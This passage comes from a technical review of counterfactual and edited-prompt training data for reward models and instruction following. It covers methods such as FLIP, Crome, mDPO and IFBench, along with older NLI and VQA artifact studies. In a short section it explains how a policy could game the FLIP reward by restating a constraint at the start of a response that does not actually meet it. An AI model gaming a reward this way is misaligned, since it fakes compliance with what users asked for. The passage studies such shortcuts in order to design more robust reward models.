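An ablation compared Crome with versions that used no ties or made them differently. Every version with ties beat the one trained only on the quality edits, and ties under unrelated prompts gave the best RewardBench average. Another version rewrote the rejected answer in its original style to match the preferred answer's content, then labeled the rewrite and the preferred answer a tie under the original prompt. This version had the best reWordBench average. Both answers in these ties are on topic, so the ties would penalize the reward model that adds 0.1 points per word only to relevant answers.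 Srivastava and colleagues found that the rewrites often failed to match the content exactly, so some of the tie labels are wrong.

Crome's lead over RRM also depends on which model writes the edits. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, the lead fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench.

### Recovering the prompt from the response

Another way to make a reward depend on the prompt is to measure how well a model can guess the prompt from the response. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) does this without training a reward model. Its method, FLIP, shows a small language model only the response and asks for the instruction that most plausibly produced it. The reward is an F1 score for the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction, which combines the share of guessed words that are right with the share of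 the real instruction's words that were recovered.

Suppose the real instruction is "Explain why the sky is blue in under 50 words" and the model guesses "Explain why the sky is blue". All six guessed words appear in the real instruction, which has ten words, so the reward is 0.75. An answer about Roman roads would get far less. But a 120-word answer about the sky could easily lead to the same guess as a 40-word one, and both would then get 0.75.

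On RewardBench 2, a reward model picks the best of four responses, so guessing gives 25%. Averaged over 13 small models, FLIP scored 59.6% on whether a response stays on topic, compared with 27.3% for the best method that asked the same models to judge directly. On precise instruction following, FLIP scored 23.3%, which was higher than the direct judges' 12.2% to 18.0% but no better than guessing.

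A policy could also game this reward by restating the constraint. For example, a response that opens with "In under 50 words, here is why the sky is blue" makes the instruction easy to guess, even if the response is far longer than 50 words. When Wang and colleagues inserted paraphrased instructions into rejected responses, FLIP still chose correctly more often than direct judges did under comparable attacks, but a policy in training would have many more chances to find a wording that works.

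Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, use recoverability to train a reward model. They represent the prompt by a language model's internal state at its last token, and train a simple decoder to predict that state from features of the response. The decoder learns from 20,000 prompts with four responses each, so that the quirks of single responses tend to average out. Its squared error, $s$, then enters the reward model's loss:

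$$-\log\sigma\big(r_w - r_l + k\,(s_w - s_l)\big)$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and $k$ sets the strength of the added term. If the prompt is easier to recover from the preferred response, $s_w$ is smaller than $s_l$ and the added term is negative. The reward model then needs a larger difference $r_w - r_l$ to reach the same loss.

The decoder's error was lower for the preferred response than for a longer or more flattering rewrite of it in 87.7% of cases. When preferred responses were compared with rejected ones, the error was lower for the preferred response only 48.7% of the time. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the error provides information that human preferences don't. It also means that the error didn't reflect whatever made the rejected responses worse, which could include broken constraints.

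With Gemma-2-9B, the added term raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%, slightly above RRM's 85.9%. With the 2-billion-parameter version, RRM did better (75.5% against 74.5%). The larger model also preferred an on-topic answer over one that drifted 64.2% of the time, up from 50.0%. It became nearly indifferent between longer and shorter versions of the same answer, which is right when the prompt doesn't mention length, but if the prompt sets a limit of 50 words, the reward model should strongly prefer an answer that meets it.

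Both methods have trouble with refusals, because the right response to a harmful request often does the opposite of what the prompt asks. Wang and colleagues left safety out of their tests. Lu and colleagues switched off their added term for the most extreme 7% of pairs, and safety accuracy still fell by 1.5 points on the larger model and 4.2 on the smaller one.

### Changing the rule instead of the topic

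*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) presents data in which the preference depends on a written criterion. Each example has one prompt, two criteria and two responses, and a different response is preferred under each criterion. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Under one criterion the essay should include nutritional and historical facts, and under the other it should consider the economic impact on the food industry. This is a crossed set in which the criterion is the edited part of the prompt.

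GPT-4 Turbo generated over 20,000 of these comparisons. Some state the criterion in a sentence, and others describe a situation that implies it. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model on a mixture of these comparisons and UltraFeedback. The table shows how often each model chose the correct response when it could see the criterion. Multifaceted Bench comes from another team and uses system prompts as the criteria.

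| | Stated criterion | Implied criterion | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model | 86.7 | 74.9 | 67.9 |
| After training on reversed preferences | 98.5 | 96.2 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1 | 74.8 | 64.0 |

Every model scored close to 50% without the criterion, so these gains must come from using the criterion. The improvement on Multifaceted Bench shows that some of the skill carries over to rules from another source.

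The training carries over less well to unusual rules. Pitis and colleagues added a criterion that asked for bad examples and told the model to rate poor responses higher. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, the trained reward model normally agreed with users 77.2% of the time. Under this criterion, agreement dropped to 51.8%, but it would have dropped to about 23% if the model had fully reversed its preferences. Before the extra training, agreement under this criterion was 64.8%.

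One possible reason is that the training criteria mostly name something the better response contains. A model can do well on such criteria by choosing the response that best matches their words and ideas, which is a more flexible version of overlap bias. This strategy would fail when the prompt asks for bad responses. Criteria that forbid a feature would test this explanation.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, tested more directly whether a reward model can apply new rules. They wrote 200 principles about content, logic, structure, style and tone, and kept 50 for testing. Their 8-billion-parameter model reads a principle, a prompt and several responses, and reasons before ranking the responses. They trained it with reinforcement learning, giving more reward for rankings closer to the consensus of four large language models. Human annotators verified the test rankings but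 not the training ones.

On the new principles, the model ordered 81.9% of response pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for the model it started from. GPT-4.1 scored 82.5%, but it was one of the four models that produced the labels. When Yu and colleagues removed the principles from training and testing, the model's accuracy fell by 14.5 points, to 67.4%, so a model can get about two thirds of the pairs right without reading the principles. This benchmark is a better test than the pineapple data of whether a model can apply an unfamiliar rule, but a less clean test of whether it reads the rule at all.

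Neither test focuses on exact constraints. A typical principle is to use clear language without jargon, not to write fewer than 50 words. *RLBFF* (2025) comes a little closer with PrincipleBench, a set of 487 response pairs in which only one response meets a given criterion. One of the criteria is whether a response misses a specific requirement in the prompt. The set includes only judgments on which three human annotators agreed.

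Safety judges face a similar problem, because companies draw the line between safe and unsafe differently. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) describes policies that sort requests by category and severity and then set which combinations count as unsafe, so the same request can need a different verdict under another policy. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four judges and found that their verdicts generally moved in the right direction when a policy became stricter or more lenient, but some verdicts also changed when only the policy's wording changed. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four to rewording under one policy and the most sensitive under another.

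Training on reversed preferences alone may not fix this, because the data would also need reworded rules that leave the verdict unchanged.

### Did the policies follow constraints better?

Most of these studies then used their reward models to train a policy or select its responses, but few checked whether the resulting responses satisfied constraints.

Mao and colleagues measured general helpfulness with AlpacaEval 2. They trained a Llama-3-8B policy with DPO on responses ranked by their reward model, and it won 40.6% of comparisons, adjusted for length. The equivalent figure was 30.5% with ordinary reward training and 39.5% with RRM. Lu and colleagues used the same benchmark but selected the best of eight responses. Their reward model raised the length-adjusted win rate only from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the unadjusted rate stayed at 41.0%.

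When Crome and an ordinary reward model each picked the best of 32 responses, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and the ordinary model's 22% of the time. Gains in accuracy may improve the policy's output only slightly, however. Crome was 9.7 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary model on RewardBench's safety category, but when each model picked from 32 responses to harmful prompts, attacks succeeded 39.4% of the time with Crome and 42.1% with the ordinary model.

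Yu and colleagues trained a policy with one written principle about safety. The policy refused slightly fewer harmless requests and offered more constructive alternatives when it refused harmful ones. Pitis and colleagues evaluated only reward models, so it is still unknown whether training on reversed criteria produces a better policy.

Wang and colleagues measured constraint following. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 policy by reinforcement learning on 12,000 real user prompts, with rewards from either FLIP or a direct rating by the same small model. The table lists the reward models' accuracy on precise instructions and the trained policies' scores.

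| Reward during training | Reward model, precise instructions | Policy, IFEval | Policy, IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 75.4 | 18.8 |
| Direct rating, Qwen3-1.7B | 13.1 | 78.0 | 19.5 |
| Direct rating, Qwen3-4B | 12.8 | 78.2 | 19.6 |
| FLIP, Qwen3-1.7B | 23.6 | 81.3 | 20.5 |
| FLIP, Qwen3-4B | 25.0 | 78.6 | 20.1 |

FLIP produced better policies than direct ratings and selected better responses to IFEval prompts when choosing among 16 candidates. But the larger FLIP model, though more accurate than the smaller one, led to a smaller gain on IFEval. On IFBench, the four trained policies' scores differ by at most 3 of 294 prompts.

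None of the four reward models did better than chance on precise instructions, yet all four policies improved on IFEval. The improvement probably came from something broader, such as answering the whole request or staying on task. A higher IFEval score after training is therefore weak evidence that the reward model can detect whether a response meets a constraint. Training policies with a reward model that had learned from edited constraints would give stronger evidence, but none of these studies did this.

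## What counterfactual data did in text classification and image questions

Researchers were changing one part of an input and keeping the rest long before anyone trained a language model on edited prompts. Starting in 2016, they tried it with systems that answer questions about images, and starting in 2019, with text classifiers. The models were weaker than today's, but the experiments included repeated tests on data from other sources, which work on written constraints mostly lacks, and several of those tests gave poor results.

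### Labels without the premise

In natural language inference, a classifier takes a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and labels a second sentence, the hypothesis, as entailed (it must be true), contradictory (it can't be true) or neutral (it might be true). The premise is like a prompt and the hypothesis is like a response, because the right label depends on both.

The best-known dataset, SNLI, has about 570,000 pairs. Crowd workers read a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67% of them correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. On MultiNLI, which draws on more varied text, the classifier scored 52% to 54%, compared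 with 35% for always choosing the most common label.

The workers often wrote contradictions using "nobody" or "no", "sleeping" (which contradicts almost any activity) or "cat" (because so many of the photos showed dogs). Their entailed hypotheses used general words such as "outdoors", perhaps because the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example. Their neutral hypotheses tended to be longer.

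This proves that a response-only shortcut existed, but not that models given the premise used it. Gururangan and colleagues tested three strong models that took both sentences as input. The best scored 93.4% on pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on pairs that it got wrong. The models therefore seem to have relied on the shortcut, but they must also have used the premise, or they would have done much worse on the harder pairs.

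Deleting the easy examples doesn't solve the problem. If we delete every contradiction containing "no", the word remains mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses and becomes a cue for those labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing the cues across labels instead.

Text written by language models has similar patterns. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could also label model-written hypotheses without the premise. Classifiers trained on one language model's data did much better on other models' data than on SNLI, which suggests that the models produce some of the same patterns. Current work on constraints may have this problem too, because a language model usually writes the edits.

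The cues in SNLI still affect research. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives less weight to training examples that a hypothesis-only model can easily classify. This changed accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 points, but SNLI's test set contains the same cues, so it is a poor measure of any benefit.

### Editing an example until its label flips

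Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit texts so that cues were balanced across labels, in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. For film reviews, workers had to reverse the sentiment, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One edit changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". Each edit took about five minutes, and the final training set had 1,707 original reviews and one edited copy of each.

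The table shows accuracy for a support vector machine (SVM), whose only input is the set of words in the text, and for BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400, half of them edited | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
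| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

After training on only the original reviews, the SVM did no better than chance on edited ones. It had learned to associate "romantic" with good reviews and "horror" with bad ones. Editors left such words unchanged, so in the combined data each word appeared about equally often with both labels and no longer helped predict the label. BERT, also trained on only the original reviews, did much better than the SVM on the edited ones.

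The benefit carried over to other kinds of text. Kaushik and colleagues tested five types of classifier on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. Training data in which half the examples were edited beat the same amount of original data in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT improved by about 4 to 5 points on each of the three datasets.

The inference data is a closer parallel than the film reviews, because a film review has no separate prompt. Workers took about 1,670 SNLI pairs and edited either the premise or the hypothesis, once for each of the two other labels. In one example, the hypothesis is "A man is outside", and the premise describes a young man laughing in front of a grill. Changing "grill" to "chair" in the premise changes the label from entailed to neutral. The hypothesis stays the same, like the response in a response-fixed pair.

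| BERT's training pairs | Original pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 3,300 with edited premises | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,300 with edited hypotheses | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| 8,300, all of the above | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

A model trained on 500,000 original pairs scored 54.3% on edited premises, 10 points lower than one trained on the 8,300 mixed pairs, which included edited premises. The larger dataset gave better results on edited hypotheses.

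Training on edited premises alone lowered accuracy on original pairs to 50.6%. This may be because each hypothesis appeared only with the two labels it did not originally have. For example, a hypothesis with "nobody" that was originally a contradiction was now always entailed or neutral, so the old cue was reversed instead of removed. Adding the original pairs gives each hypothesis all three labels. Response-fixed preference pairs avoid this problem because each one includes both a prompt that the response satisfies and one that it doesn't.

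Some of the gain on edited test data may come from familiarity with the editors' style. BERT distinguished edited reviews from originals 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That familiarity can't explain the improvement on Amazon, Yelp and Twitter, where nobody had edited the text.

### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of edit for testing. Experts on ten datasets, often their creators, made small edits to test examples, usually changing the right answer. An example and its edited versions form a contrast set. A model is "consistent" on a set only if it gets every example in it right.

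Consistency is a stricter measure than accuracy. The word-counting reward model from the introduction is right on one of the two same-prompt comparisons in the crossed set, so its accuracy is 50%, but its consistency is zero.

The table gives results for five of the ten datasets, using models that were among the best at the time.

| Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
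| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Whether a sentence fits two photos | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Which word a phrase modifies | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The task about claims contains edits that work like a response-fixed pair. The argument that school uniforms emphasize social divisions opposes the claim that uniforms should be worn, but supports the claim when "worn" is changed to "banned".

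The bottom row shows that a model may make little use of the part that changed. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", the last phrase describes the demanding. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", it describes the talks. A program that guessed at random would get both sentences right a quarter of the time. The tested program did so 17.3% of the time, so it mostly chose the same reading whatever came after "with".

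The researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets and scored only 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited examples than on the originals, so the edited examples were not simply harder.

Gardner and colleagues warn that a contrast set can show that a model has the wrong rule but can't confirm that it has the right one, since nobody can write every possible edit. They kept their edits out of training. Li and colleagues used the same method to produce their training data and their edited test prompts, which made their test easier in this respect. They also scored original and edited prompts separately, so their results don't show how often a policy satisfied both versions. This rate, called consistency, would be easy to measure for written constraints.

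### No better than ordinary data

Kaushik and colleagues had not tested their inference models on another dataset. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and tested it on a different dataset, MultiNLI. They trained it on the 8,300 mixed pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, or on only the 1,700 pairs that the workers had started from.

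The mixed pairs were better than the 1,700 starting pairs but no better than the same number of ordinary pairs, so the edits had helped only by adding more data. They also made the data less varied, with 42,500 different four-word sequences in the mixed set and 60,200 in the ordinary set. Earlier work had found that crowd workers take about as long to edit an example as to write a new one, so editing didn't save money either.

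MultiNLI is not an ideal test because negation is a cue for contradiction there too, so a model that has stopped relying on the cue can score lower. But Huang and colleagues also ran a test in which the cue is misleading. They added "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the right label unchanged. The model trained on the mixed pairs did worse than both others on this test, even though its training data included all 1,700 starting pairs. The edits had apparently made the model rely more on the negation cue.

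Cost matters less now that language models write the edits. The loss of variety is still a concern, because changing one constraint at a time produces many nearly identical prompts.

### How an edit can hide a valid feature

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offered the explanation that a model can learn to rely only on the words that were edited. Suppose a premise says that a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" is entailed. Changing "eating" to "drinking" makes it a contradiction. Every other word now appears once with each label, so a model that learns from word counts will use only the verb. It will miss the contradiction in "The three children near the lady are eating something".

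Suppose a dataset has 100 unedited examples, and each of three features predicts the right label in 80 of them. Two of the features are valid (whether the verb matches the premise, and whether the number does), and the third is a shortcut (whether the hypothesis is short). Editors then copy each example and change the verb in the copy, which flips the label.

| Feature | Right in 100 unedited examples | Right in 100 edited copies | Right overall |
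|---|---|---|---|
| Verb matches | 80 | 80 | 80% |
| Number matches | 80 | 20 | 50% |
| Hypothesis is short | 80 | 20 | 50% |

The number and the length stay the same when the label flips, so wherever either one predicted the original label correctly, it predicts the new label incorrectly. The edits remove the shortcut, as intended, but they also make a valid feature look just as useless.

Joshi and He also proved a result of this kind for a linear classifier. In their model, the valid features together are as informative as the shortcut. Let $a$ be the share of the valid signal that belongs to the edited features. The error is the mean squared gap between the classifier's output and that of an ideal classifier, on test data where the shortcut no longer predicts anything. Solving the model gives

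$$\text{error without edits} = \frac{1}{6}, \qquad \text{error with edits} = \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

If the edits cover every valid feature, $a = 1$ and the error is zero. If they cover a quarter of the signal, the error is 0.30, nearly twice what it would be with no edits. Under the paper's stated assumptions, the error with edits equals the error without them at $a = 0.5$. The paper puts this threshold at about 0.77, which seems to be a mistake, but either way editing too few features increases the error.

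To test this on real data, Joshi and He sorted Kaushik and colleagues' edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

| Training data | Test: word replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: number changed | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
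| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on one type of edit generally helped with that type and hurt with others. Training on phrase replacements did less harm, probably because that category is broad. With the amount of data fixed, accuracy on MultiNLI rose as the training data included more types of edit.

The same experiment had better results on BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions, where training on word replacements raised accuracy on all five types of edit tested. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits, so the ordinary examples may have kept the other features useful.

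Stronger models benefited less from edited data. On MultiNLI, BERT scored 60.2% with it and 59.7% without it, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with it and 73.8% without it. Joshi and He also found that the edits increased the share of contradictions among hypotheses with a negation, which fits the earlier result on "and false is not true".

Looser edits may help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite film reviews more freely, and in some settings the rewritten reviews were better training data than the minimal human edits.

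The problem carries over only partly to preference pairs. A classifier learns from one example at a time, so a feature that appears equally with both labels loses its weight. But when a response-fixed pair's prompts differ only in the word limit, a response that includes the required word "sunlight" includes it under both prompts. The keyword cancels, so the loss doesn't directly train the model to follow or ignore that requirement. KTO is closer to the classifier's case because it labels single responses. Training could still weaken an unedited constraint as a side effect, and experiments would have to show how many constraints the edits need to cover.

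### The same question about two pictures

Picture questions have the same structure. The picture and the question together form the prompt, and the answer is the response.

In VQA, an early dataset of questions about pictures, many questions were easy to answer without looking at the picture. "Tennis" was right for 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "yes" was right for 87% of those beginning "Do you see a". In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) therefore looked for a second picture for each question. Workers saw the 24 most similar photos in the collection and chose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new photo. The resulting dataset had about 1.1 million picture-question pairs.

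The table compares a model that saw only the question with MCB, the winner of a 2016 competition on the original data.

| Training data | Test data | Question only | MCB | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 48.2 | 60.4 | 12.2 |
| Original | Balanced | 41.4 | 54.2 | 12.8 |
| Balanced, same size | Balanced | 41.5 | 56.1 | 14.6 |
| Balanced, full size | Balanced | 43.0 | 59.1 | 16.1 |

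Balanced training data increased MCB's lead over the question-only model, so MCB was using the pictures more. But its accuracy rose by only 1.9 points when the amount of data was held equal, and doubling the data added another 3.1 points.

The question alone was still fairly informative about the answer after balancing. For 22% of the questions, workers could find no suitable second photo, such as when they needed a banana that wasn't yellow. About 9% of the new photos had the same answer as the original. Written constraints are easier to balance in this respect, because a developer can ask for at least 100 words as easily as for under 50.

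### Preference training that ignored the picture

The same problem appeared when developers applied DPO to models that process both pictures and text. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained the 3-billion-parameter model Bunny on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every picture removed. The model trained without pictures did as well or slightly better on MMHalBench, which tests whether answers contain made-up details, so the model had apparently learned which answers read better.

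mDPO adds a comparison that keeps the response fixed and changes the picture, training the model to make the preferred answer more likely with the original picture than with a cropped copy. Another added term discourages the preferred answer from becoming less likely during training. The table shows MMHalBench scores, from 0 to 6, and the percentage of Object HalBench responses that mention an object not in the picture.

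| Bunny | MMHalBench (higher is better) | Made-up objects (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.11 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 |
| mDPO without the picture comparison | 2.36 | 40.3 |
| mDPO without the added likelihood term | 2.50 | 34.3 |
| mDPO with an unrelated picture | 2.81 | 40.7 |
| mDPO with 20–50% crops | 2.92 | 33.7 |
| mDPO with 0–20% crops (standard) | 2.96 | 27.0 |

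Both parts helped, and they worked best together. Adding a comparison between the picture and an unrelated one reduced made-up objects no more than the likelihood term did alone. This is good evidence for small edits, because an unrelated picture is as easy to rule out as an unrelated prompt.

Bunny may have made fewer mistakes partly because its responses mentioned fewer objects. On a third test, AMBER, the share of responses with made-up content fell from 65% to 38%, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 76% to 67%. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model, the share of responses with made-up content fell less, from 35% to 25%, but the share of real objects mentioned did not fall.

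Cropping has no good equivalent for written constraints, because cropping an image can remove the evidence for an answer, while deleting a constraint from a prompt never makes a good response wrong.

### Pictures that differ in one detail

In mDPO the original picture always wins, so a model can use the prompt-only shortcut of spotting which picture has been cropped. *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by pairing pictures that each have their own correct description. One picture might show a dog and the other a cat in the same scene. Each picture wins with its own description and loses with the other's, so the data form crossed sets.

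Their loss rewards the model for giving each description a higher probability with the matching picture than with no picture, and a lower probability with the contradictory picture. They had found that an untrained model did roughly the opposite. Over 1,000 examples, it typically gave a caption the highest probability with no picture and the lowest with the correct one.

Most of the pictures came from image-editing or image-generating software, which sometimes failed to make the intended change. The team therefore kept only the roughly 11,000 pairs that were similar in overall meaning but differed in visual detail. The table shows the average percentage change over nine scores for a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model.

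| Method | Training data | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | ordinary preferences | −0.1% |
| DPO | picture pairs | +4.7% |
| mDPO | ordinary preferences | +1.9% |
| mDPO | picture pairs | +4.7% |
| Symmetrical method | picture pairs | +8.6% |
| Symmetrical method | unfiltered picture pairs | +6.8% |
| One direction only | picture pairs | +6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | both correct combinations | −2.0% |

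As with IOPO, the data and the loss both seem to matter. The new data improved DPO by almost 5 points, and the new loss added about 4 more. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct combinations lowered the average, so the model also needed examples of the wrong combinations.

More than half of the 8.6% improvement comes from two scores on MMHalBench, so the improvement was less broad than the figure suggests. The test of symmetry also doesn't fully isolate the effect of symmetry, because training in one direction removes half of the comparisons as well as the balance, and either could account for the lost 2.6 points.

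*PEA-DPO* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can fail on such pairs. It may not assign an answer a sufficiently higher probability with the right picture than with the wrong one, or it may fail to prefer the right answer even when given the right picture. The reward model with a length bonus of 3 ranked both response-fixed pairs correctly, so it had only the second problem.

### Better edits and cheaper negatives

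Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, argue that pictures retrieved from a database or generated from a description differ too much from the original in style and background, so a model can reject the wrong picture without checking the relevant detail. They had one model plan a single change and another edit only that part of the picture, and they rewrote the original answer as little as possible to fit the new picture. Edited pictures can still contain visible traces of the editing.

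They then put both pictures into one prompt, in random order, and added an instruction to respond based on the first or the second. They compare both answers under the same prompt, so $\log Z(x)$ cancels. The task also becomes following a written instruction, because the pictures stay the same and only the word "first" or "second" determines which answer is right. Because people normally supply one picture, another loss term transfers what the model learns to single-picture prompts.

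Deng and colleagues report the best overall results on five benchmarks, and their edited pictures also improved other training methods. But only 828 of their 19,453 edits change a relation between objects, such as their relative positions. The rest change an object's attributes or whether it is present, so the data may not help much with questions about relations.

Liu and colleagues pair similar photos from an existing collection instead of editing them. This leaves no editing traces, but the paired photos differ in more than one way. Written constraints largely avoid this trade-off, because an edit can change one requirement and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

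Other recent methods build the rejected side with less work. *BTS* (2026) uses the answer the model gives without seeing the picture, much as MuSC uses a response to a prompt with some constraints missing. Unlike MuSC, it discards the pair if that answer matches or contains the correct one. A verifier could similarly discard pairs whose rejected response happens to meet the missing constraints. *HII-DPO* (2026) creates pictures that tend to make a particular model mention absent objects, then pairs responses that are identical up to the sentence with the mistake. *Learning More from Less* (2026) applies the older method to charts, training on two answers to one chart and on one answer with two charts.

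### When the model ignores the instruction

Robot policies that take both camera images and written instructions tend to have the opposite problem of neglecting the instruction, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). In their training data, the scene often predicts the task. If a table with a cup on it always comes with "pick up the cup", the policy can succeed without reading the instruction. Giving it a different instruction for a familiar scene exposes the shortcut.

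Models can therefore neglect part of the input, such as a picture or a sentence, when the rest is enough to predict the answer. Some written constraints are also predictable from the rest of the prompt. If every request for a product description in the training data sets a limit of under 50 words, a policy can learn to keep product descriptions short without using the limit. Edited prompts that require a long product description would break that link, but changing the length requirements in unrelated essay prompts might not.

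## Which requirements the edited prompts reach

A policy trained on prompts with edited word limits may still fail to follow requests for French or a friendly tone, or even a word limit that is phrased unusually. How much it learns beyond the edited constraints depends partly on coverage, the range of constraints and situations in the edited prompts.

### Constraints absent from training

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test whether instruction following transfers to new constraints. They collected some of its 58 constraints from users of language models and wrote the rest by hand. They attached these constraints to unreleased requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and human annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. When IFBench came out in July 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it, while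 some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval.

The 8-billion-parameter model whose IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6 after reinforcement learning improved unevenly:

| Kind of IFBench constraint | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| Format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| Words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| Sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |

The training set included 29 constraints that the team designed around skills models lacked, such as counting and copying from the prompt. IFBench tests those skills too, using constraints the model had not seen in training, so the skills it tests were not entirely new to the model.

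The team also varied which constraints the model trained on. Adding more of IFEval's constraints to the 29 improved IFEval scores but made less difference on IFBench. When they left out one category of constraint at a time, IFEval scores fell most without length limits or keywords and hardly changed without letter case or format. A policy can apparently pick up some kinds of requirement from training on others, but length limits need examples of their own. Those examples should span many values, because training on a wider range of numbers than the test used did about as well as training on the test's own range, and often better.

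Where the constraint appears in the conversation also matters. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on constraints in the user's first message, on constraints the user added later when asking for a rewrite, or on a mixture of both.

| Training data | IFBench, constraint in first message | IFBench, constraint added later |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint in first message | 45.9 | 71.7 |
| Constraint added later | 34.7 | 68.6 |
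| Mixture | 54.8 | 72.9 |

Before training, the model scored 31.3 when the constraint was in the first message. Training only on later constraints raised that score by about 3 points, while training on the mixture raised it by more than 23.

Most methods that edit prompts use DPO, so it matters whether DPO transfers as well as reinforcement learning. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model both ways on the same prompts. Reinforcement learning scored 89.7 on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7, but their IFBench scores were 30.6 and 29.3, so nearly all of reinforcement learning's advantage was on familiar constraints. Li and colleagues used DPO with edited IFEval prompts on a different model and got a similar gain, from 26.5 to 32.0.

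The 30.6 is also far below the 44.6 from the team's main training run. The comparison used only prompts for which at least one of five models had satisfied every constraint, so it left out many of the hardest prompts, which may explain part of the gap.

IFBench is no longer so difficult for the best models. By mid-2026, the highest score measured by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, was 83.3%, for Grok 4.3. Models may have become better at following unfamiliar constraints, but the constraints have been public since 2025, and developers could have trained on similar ones, as many did with IFEval. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of transfer than it was at first. Goldstein and colleagues classify IFBench's constraints as applying to the whole response, so a good score doesn't show that a model can follow a requirement for one part, such as "mention the cost in the second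 section".

### Requirements that code cannot check

An edited prompt is useful for training only if someone can decide which responses satisfy it. This is easy for "under 50 words" and much harder for "sound less pushy" or "be honest about the risks". Some benchmarks make the decision more definite by breaking instructions into yes-or-no questions, though a judge model can still answer a question wrongly. InFoBench, for example, splits 500 instructions into 2,250 questions.

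Training on checkable edits may also help models follow other requirements. Li and colleagues' policies, which were trained on such edits, also improved by 4.5 to 6.6 points on FollowBench. But FollowBench covers format as well as content, situation and style, so some of the gain may come from constraints much like those in training.

Judge errors affect some pairs much more than others. In the verifier test by Li and colleagues, the judge model rejected 29 of 81 correct responses and accepted 4 of 27 incorrect ones. Suppose a judge with these error rates checks one response under an original prompt and an edited one, and its errors on the two checks are independent.

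| The response really satisfies | Correct outcome | False preference |
|---|---|---|
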